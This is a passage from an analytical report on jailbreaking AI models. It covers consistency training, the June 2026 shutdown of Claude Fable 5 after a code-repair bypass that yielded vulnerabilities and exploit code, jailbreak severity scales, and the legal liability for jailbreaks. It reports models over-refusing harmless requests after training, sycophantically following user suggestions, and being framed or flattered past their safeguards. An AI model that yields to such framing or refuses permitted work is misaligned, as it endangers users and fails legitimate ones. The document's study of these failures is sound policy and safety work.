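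Matching the answers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one set of prompts and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. But it also cut the share of harmless requests that Gemini answered when they looked dangerous, from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test and from 89.5% to 77.9% on another. Matching the activations reduced both rates less. On the first set of prompts, 52.2% of jailbreaks still succeeded, and on the first test Gemini still answered 95.2% of the harmless requests.

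The harmless requests numbered only 105 and 86, and they were much trickier than ordinary traffic. Another copy of Gemini judged the answers, and the researchers agreed with its verdicts on harmless requests only 79% of the time in a sample of difficult cases. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless look-alikes to the training would reduce the over-refusal. That seems likely, because the researchers had kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak. With no examples in which context made a request acceptable, the training taught the model to refuse when context was added.

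The method had a much smaller downside when applied to factual questions. The researchers trained Gemini to ignore wrong answers that users suggested to multiple-choice questions. It then avoided the suggested answer 89.2% of the time, up from 86.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about one point. Ignoring the user's suggestion does little harm here because the right answer is the same for everyone, whereas the right decision about sharing dangerous information can depend on who is asking.

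*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the comparison to four methods and five models, and measures sycophancy as a difference between two probabilities:

P(suggested answer | user suggests it) − P(suggested answer | no suggestion)

A model scores zero if the suggestion doesn't affect it, even if it gives the wrong answer equally often with and without the suggestion. Consistency is therefore useful only if the model's answer without the suggestion is right, and Irpan and colleagues warn that their method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

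Someone also has to decide which parts of a prompt are irrelevant. Compliments almost always are, but a user's age matters. OpenAI trains Astra to apply stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic role-play when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. An earlier mention of suicide should also change how a model answers a question about medicine. A model that ignored everything except the latest request would be harder to manipulate with flattery, but more dangerous to a person in crisis.

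A more defensible rule would let context change the model's manner freely. Unproven signs of danger could also make the model more careful, but a user's unverified claim would not be enough to obtain hazardous information. Manner and content can be separated to some extent, since after the activation training Gemini sometimes stayed in the character a user had requested but still withheld the forbidden instructions.

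This would satisfy a user who wants a patient or informal tutor, but not the nurse who needs to know a lethal dose. A check outside the conversation would help her more than a sympathetic model. Anthropic already runs verification programmes for biologists and security professionals, and OpenAI restricts Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to approved users. These schemes require evidence that someone is a professional instead of relying on their word. But users must identify themselves to the company, and the schemes don't help a parent with no credential who has found a child beside an open bottle of pills.

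## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Developers normally decide how strict a filter should be and what to do when somebody gets past it, but in June 2026 the US government stepped in. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, officials who had learned of a jailbreak barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Yet Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase (the source files of a program) and fix any flaws.

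### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, they were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only cyber defence programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites an unnamed source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

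The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

How the finding reached the White House is less certain. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Several outlets reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. Amazon did not confirm this. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. According to Nolan, an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. This is also unconfirmed,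 but it would make the report look less like an investor acting against its own investment.

Some of these claims became stronger as people repeated them. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, refers to reports that researchers at "several other companies" had also jailbroken the model. Axios had reported only that the other companies called.

An administration official told Axios that colleagues spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic did not take them down, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter imposing export controls. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official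 confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the country. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

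An export control is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the technique while a Canadian hospital lost access to the model. The order protected against misuse in general only because Anthropic couldn't apply it as written.

Talks began over the weekend. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Bloomberg and described in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because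 Anthropic could control who used it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

### A refusal or a misunderstanding

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the order in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and officials "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he declined. Sacks wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

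Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it had to treat a bypass that lets people operate that weapon as serious. This is a fair challenge, since Anthropic had itself called Mythos too risky for general release. But it assumes that the bypass gave users the capabilities that make Mythos dangerous, which Anthropic denies. Sacks's account is on the record but partly second-hand, because he presented it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside government.

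Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company described the finding as a potential narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Anthropic doubted that any developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, an objection that would hold even if the bypass had been serious.

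Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. But in the same statement, Anthropic described a report that it had already reviewed and believed to be the basis of the order, which weakens the complaint. The statement doesn't mention the code demonstrating an exploit, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June.

The two accounts of Amodei's response conflict less than their tone suggests. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* relays a Politico report that he argued in three phone calls that the bypass did not amount to a jailbreak. Both sides seem to agree that he defended the model instead of withdrawing it, but they disagree about how much time and information he had. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never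 have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. But if the 90-minute deadline is accurate, only a pause was realistic, since the company and the government then spent about two weeks on the fix.

Other explanations for the order rest on unnamed sources. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) blamed personality clashes and haste for the use of a "blunt instrument". Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access. In Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, officials suspected the group of accessing Mythos, but in Nolan's they suspected it of using Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan adds that Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

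### When fixing code counts as a jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) quotes her conclusion that asking a model to repair a file, explain the repair and test it "is not a guardrail bypass". She considers this work the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so any model that is good at repair will also reveal weaknesses.

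She signed an open letter with about 100 security professionals, some from Google, Nvidia and Adobe. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the letter. SC Media reports that the signatories addressed it to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The signatories argued that the technique only enabled secure code review, that several other models could do the same work, and that removing the model hurt defenders while Chinese models were improving.

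The signatories also claimed that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at both than any other model. The claim about code review doesn't depend on this one, because a model can be exceptionally dangerous in general and still produce nothing exceptional in response to a particular request.

Whether the output helps defenders doesn't settle whether the request got past a safeguard. It bears on how much the bypass matters. Anthropic itself called the technique a bypass once the dispute was over. In early July, Anthropic published the four categories into which Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity work:

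| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage, taking stolen data out of a network | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
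| Benign | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Amazon's finding falls into three of these categories. Fixing a known flaw is benign, and finding one that GPT-5.5 could also find is low-risk, but writing code that exploits a flaw seems high-risk. Anthropic still classed the whole finding as minor because every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. That is a reasonable judgement about danger, but it means the type of task alone doesn't determine how serious a bypass is.

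The request is a poor example of vibe hacking because, as Anthropic describes it, it involves no flattery, borrowed authority or cover story. It becomes a pretext only if the user doesn't want the code repaired. As with the nurse who asks about lethal doses, the model can't tell what the user intends from the wording.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It sorts jailbreaks into three levels of severity. A minor jailbreak gets a request through this margin without reaching anything the company really wants to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

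Every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a government that acted against any model with one would have to act against them all. Acting only on universal jailbreaks avoids this problem, but universality doesn't determine how much harm a jailbreak could do. A narrow jailbreak could do great harm if it let attackers find, say, an unknown flaw in software that runs power stations, while a universal jailbreak of a weak model might give them nothing they didn't already have.

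Officials seem to have judged the threat by the model's capability rather than by whether the jailbreak was universal. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after six hours of trying, yet that model was still publicly available in June. The June order responded to what Anthropic called a narrow bypass of a more capable model. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they fell short of the bar set by Mythos. That policy is defensible, but under it the important question is what the bypass unlocked.

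Anthropic's evidence on this is good but incomplete. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several found them. This shows that the reported results were not unusual, but it doesn't show whether the same technique could have got harder flaws past the filter.

A better test would plant flaws of varying difficulty in unfamiliar code and count how many each system found. Let F be the number that Fable finds with the technique, B the number that the best other public model finds, and M the number that Mythos finds. The share of Mythos's advantage that the technique unlocks is then:

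(F − B) / (M − B)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the other model finds 60 flaws and Mythos finds 90, a gap of 30. If Fable finds 61 with the technique, its share of the gap is 1/30, or about 3%, and Anthropic is right to call the bypass minor. If Fable finds 85, its share is 25/30, or about 83%, and Sacks is right that the barrier between the two versions has failed. A report listing only a few easy flaws would look the same in both cases.

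### The new filter and the settlement

Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Her first prediction seems to have been too pessimistic, but the second seems right. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although it gives no figure. Users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much.

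The 99% figure applies to one known technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how well the filter handles other wordings. Even for that technique, a 1% failure rate would give a user about an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent tries. Anthropic expects that whatever gets through won't be detailed enough to help an attacker.

According to Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The user may therefore get much the same answer unless the older model's safeguards block it. This fits Anthropic's position that the answer was never dangerous, but it also suggests that the new filter did more to satisfy the government than to keep these particular results from an attacker.

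The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) checked the safeguards for the government. It is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly even of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic claims only that CAISI endorsed the safeguards in general. Lutnick confirmed on X that the government had relaxed the controls after two weeks of work with the company.

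Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards. It will assign staff to help with the testing, and provide joint research teams and computing power. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the fixes for independent testing, and show them its threat reports before publication. These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic said it wanted rules set through "strong regulation" that would apply equally to its competitors.

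Anthropic set up a round-the-clock team to monitor reports of jailbreaks and opened a channel for outside researchers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting anyone submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish after coordinating the timing with the company. But the channel pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so a researcher who found a way to get instructions for a biological weapon would have to report it another way.

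The order affected other developers too. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Officials later presented AI companies with a voluntary review process for new models, but the AI Now Institute reports that only participating companies would see the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a finding like Amazon's would lead to the same response.

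### Rating a jailbreak's severity

During the shutdown, the White House and Anthropic began drafting a way to judge when a security flaw in a model should lead to intervention, according to two unnamed officials cited in Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026). In early July, Anthropic published its own draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

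Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get an initial level. The table applies the axes to Amazon's finding, using the public descriptions of it:

| Axis | What scores low | What scores high | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Zero if Anthropic's comparisons are representative |
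| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it revealed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | The first or second try produces a working attack | Easy to prompt, but most of the output was not an attack |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | High after the press coverage |

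If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however simple or widely known it is. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding that took Fable 5 offline for all users would therefore be rated informational. If the technique had unlocked most of Mythos's advantage, it would score high on capability gain and discoverability, and perhaps on the other two axes. The scale shows what the two sides disagreed about, but it couldn't have settled the dispute because they would have scored capability gain differently.

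The timing also matters, because Anthropic wrote this rule just after a dispute in which the rule favours it. The rule is still reasonable, since an attacker gains little from a jailbreak that does no more than free software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while an attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

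The baseline moves as tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of added danger, but it also means that if one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of every other developer's models get lower severity scores.

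Assessors can raise the initial level, for instance if a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. Moussouris defended the model by arguing that nobody could fix the Fable technique, but under this rule her argument would count towards a higher rating. It isn't clear whether assessors can still raise the level when a zero on the first axis has already stopped the scoring.

CNAS proposed a different set of axes on 26 June: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and agent work, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people can reproduce it. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for long conversations and agent work, though whether a jailbreak survives them matters a great deal when an agent can carry out an attack by itself. More importantly, CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak,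 try variations and test it on models from several companies, so that someone other than the developer would measure the capability gain. Officials could then choose a response, from a patch to limiting access to verified users to a full shutdown.

### Criticism and the November version

In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted it knew little about the specifics. It was more suspicious of the draft scale, which it saw as a bid to write rules for the whole industry.

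Resilient Cyber raised a similar concern about companies maintaining the scale used to judge their own models. It also pointed to the history of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was the model for Anthropic's scale. CVSS gave people a common language, but organisations misused its scores to decide what to fix first, even though the scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does. A jailbreak score would have the same gap, since one technique could be trivial on a customer service chatbot and disastrous on an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent group to maintain the scale, ideally AIVSS, a scoring project run by the security organisation OWASP. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he has a stake in who runs it.

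In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components that closely match Anthropic's axes, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The forum again treats capability gain as the most important component, and warns that a jailbreak with a score of zero can still be harmful, though it is a matter for ordinary security practice. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework until then.

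The new framework involves more of the industry but leaves the companies whose models it rates in charge of the scale. It also remains limited to cybersecurity, so it would not score the chatbot's agreement to sell Chris Bakke a Tahoe for one dollar. Neither would Anthropic's draft, which excluded ordinary fraud and attempts to make Claude reveal its system prompt.

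## Responsibility under law, contracts and standards

Responsibility for harm from a jailbreak could fall on the user who persuaded the model, the developer who trained it or the company that offered it to customers. A severity score can help a developer decide how urgently to fix the jailbreak, but it doesn't determine who is responsible. Most of the rules that apply to these parties are older than chatbots, and courts have only begun to apply those rules to conversational jailbreaks.

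### What users agree to

Anyone who opens an account with a large provider accepts its terms. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", which is broad enough to cover using a false credential or prolonged flattery to do so. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, lists other common bans, including those on illegal activity, impersonation and invasions of privacy. Providers can enforce their terms by closing accounts. OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, and it has threatened to ban users who tried to "trick" a model into revealing its hidden reasoning.

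Providers' terms of use have had little force beyond account bans. As of December 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* reported no known case of a developer going to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, even after clear misuse. A provider suing for breach of contract would normally have to prove a loss, and output such as a rude joke causes it almost none. Copyright is not much help either. Anthropic, for instance, gives users its rights in Claude's output only if they follow the terms, but US law probably doesn't recognise a developer as the author of that output, so the company may have no rights to withhold. Account bans also can't stop people who run an openly released model on their own computers, because they don't need an account.

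### Whether persuasion is unauthorised access

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate in a police database for money had not exceeded his access, because he was entitled to use the database even though he broke his department's rules. The Court compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. A person with a ChatGPT account is entitled to send it messages, and lying in one of them looks more like the sergeant's misuse than a break-in. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* also considers it a stretch to call such prompting hacking under the Act.

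The case is harder when a chatbot can open other people's records. Suppose a user poses as a manager and gets another customer's file. The company had closed that file to him, and a prosecutor could argue that the chatbot's instruction to refuse was the gate. But *Van Buren* left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a written rule, and a trained refusal is not clearly either. Such a gate is also a poor guide to what users are allowed to do, because models in the 2026 Wharton experiment complied with borderline requests about a third of the time without any persuasion.

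British law may reach further. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to make a computer perform a function in order to gain access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if whoever controls that kind of access has not consented to it. Applying this test in 1999, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's permission to view some customers' accounts did not extend to others. By the same reasoning, permission to chat with a bot need not include permission to extract its system prompt. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the user knew the access was unauthorised, which is difficult when the company's own software produced the text.

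Fraud law more easily covers lies told for money. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine, with or without a human involved, so a shopper who dishonestly claims to be staff to get a discount from a chatbot could be committing fraud. The law is clearer for attackers who use AI agents to carry out cybercrime, because breaking into a government's network is a crime whatever they told Claude beforehand.

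OpenAI has described prompting as hacking in defending a civil lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its evidence included ChatGPT answers that closely copied its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. In a passage of its motion quoted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, OpenAI blamed "deceptive prompts that blatantly violate OpenAI's terms of use" and added that normal people don't use the products this way. The Times answered that it had prompted the model with the opening words of its own articles.

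Aharon Horwitz made a similar argument about the shoppers at Watsonville. In the newspaper's case, the argument has some force on how often ordinary users see copied articles, but much less on whether the model could reproduce them, because even a deceptive prompt can't draw out a long passage that the model hasn't retained. In April 2025 the judge let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead.

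### Protection for good-faith testers

Rules broad enough to cover vibe hackers also cover people who look for weaknesses to report them. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, once warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and it cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers were investigating at the time whether such models reproduced copyrighted work, and they complained that the warning would deter them. Midjourney then removed the sentence, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

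*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more from day to day, since a researcher without an account can't test the models. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that policy doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it isn't obvious that getting a chatbot to flatter a bigot counts as security research.

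The case for protection is strong because much of what outsiders know about these weaknesses comes from people who broke the terms. Mindgard, like Shen and colleagues, found that companies don't reliably respond to private reports. Later programmes, such as Anthropic's channel for jailbreak reports, have only partly solved this problem.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would also call themselves testers, as the attackers in the Mexican and espionage cases did. This is a serious problem for a model that has to decide within seconds, but less so for a safe harbour, because a company or court applies it afterwards and can check whether the person reported the flaw, kept other people's data or demanded money. The attacker with suspected links to ShinyHunters, who claimed genuine bounties from companies he had also extorted, would fail such a test.

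### The developer's duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Vibe hacking easily fits this definition, because people have long lied to and flattered each other, and ChatGPT's users began sharing role-play jailbreaks within weeks of its release. But the Act mainly uses the phrase in its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Those duties do not yet apply, and when they do, they won't cover most general chatbots or a car dealer's sales chatbot.

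The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must test it adversarially, document the tests, reduce the systemic risks they reveal and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate these models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

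The Act doesn't specify which adversaries the tests should imitate. The accompanying voluntary code of practice is a little more specific. Companies that sign it promise safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. A developer could satisfy that wording by testing against a large set of encoded prompts and never against a patient, friendly user like Mindgard's tester.

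When European rules mention manipulation, they nearly always mean AI systems manipulating people. The Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the code lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks. The closest provision on people manipulating AI systems requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their weaknesses to change how they behave. Customers using the ordinary chat window may fall outside this provision because they are arguably neither unauthorised nor third parties.

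### Frontier laws in the American states

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

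Few of the cases described so far would count as catastrophic under California law. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the incident is a cyberattack, the model must also have carried it out without meaningful human oversight. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so it might have fallen outside the definition even if it had done far more damage. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm is generally not a reportable incident.

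These thresholds are reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but they mean that the frontier laws cover vibe hacking only in extreme cases, such as when a user persuades a model to help make a biological weapon. Responsibility for more common harms depends largely on product liability, negligence and consumer protection law.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They call the death a predictable result of OpenAI's design choices, and say the company used its technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.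 Their amended complaint, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, also alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules months before he died, so that ChatGPT tried to comfort him and keep him engaged where it would previously have refused.

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued he had repeatedly bypassed ChatGPT's safety mechanisms. The filing's list of causes includes "unforeseeable use", and OpenAI relied on terms that forbid users to seek advice on self-harm, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described serious risk factors that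 predated his use of it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI says the complaint quotes the conversations selectively, but it filed the fuller logs under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account of them.

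Much of the dispute depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the family bases its product liability claim on the argument that ChatGPT performed less safely than an ordinary customer would expect. In California, misuse is a complete defence to such a claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Lesser fault by the user can reduce the damages without ending the case.

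The terms may therefore hurt OpenAI's argument as well as help it. They show that the company told users not to seek this kind of advice, which means it had probably foreseen that some would. Similarly, the 100 referrals to help show a safeguard working, but they also suggest that the system had detected the danger many times.

Research also suggests that the weakness was foreseeable. Wei and colleagues had explained in 2023 how the framing of a request could defeat safety training. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and ask ChatGPT about dangerous subjects. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT usually warned them, but gave detailed answers once they offered a simple, innocent-sounding reason. The study was not peer reviewed. Because it came out after Raine's death, it can't establish what OpenAI knew at the time and shows only that the weakness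 was easy to find. The family must still prove separately that ChatGPT caused the death.

"Circumvention" is also a doubtful description of such conversations. Lu and colleagues saw models drift out of character in therapy-like conversations even though the simulated users weren't trying to jailbreak them. They tested other models, so the finding doesn't explain what happened here, but it means that a safeguard can fail in a long conversation with a distressed user who isn't trying to defeat it.

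The case has not reached a verdict. In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the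 families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### Other routes to the developer

OpenAI raised different defences in October 2026, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that a chatbot's maker isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts accept the second argument, strict product liability would not apply and foreseeable misuse would matter only in negligence. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and makes reasonably foreseeable use a factor in whether it is defective.

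State attorneys general have brought lawsuits that depend less on any one conversation. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims. The attorneys general also allege that some guardrails are easy to circumvent, and cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

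Blaming the user is a weaker defence against a charge of misleading advertising. If a company advertises a safeguard that a teenager can talk his way past, the advertisement may mislead parents even if the teenager broke the terms of use. But a legal claim about advertising doesn't establish how good the safeguard should have been, and the company could respond by promising less.

### The company that deploys the model

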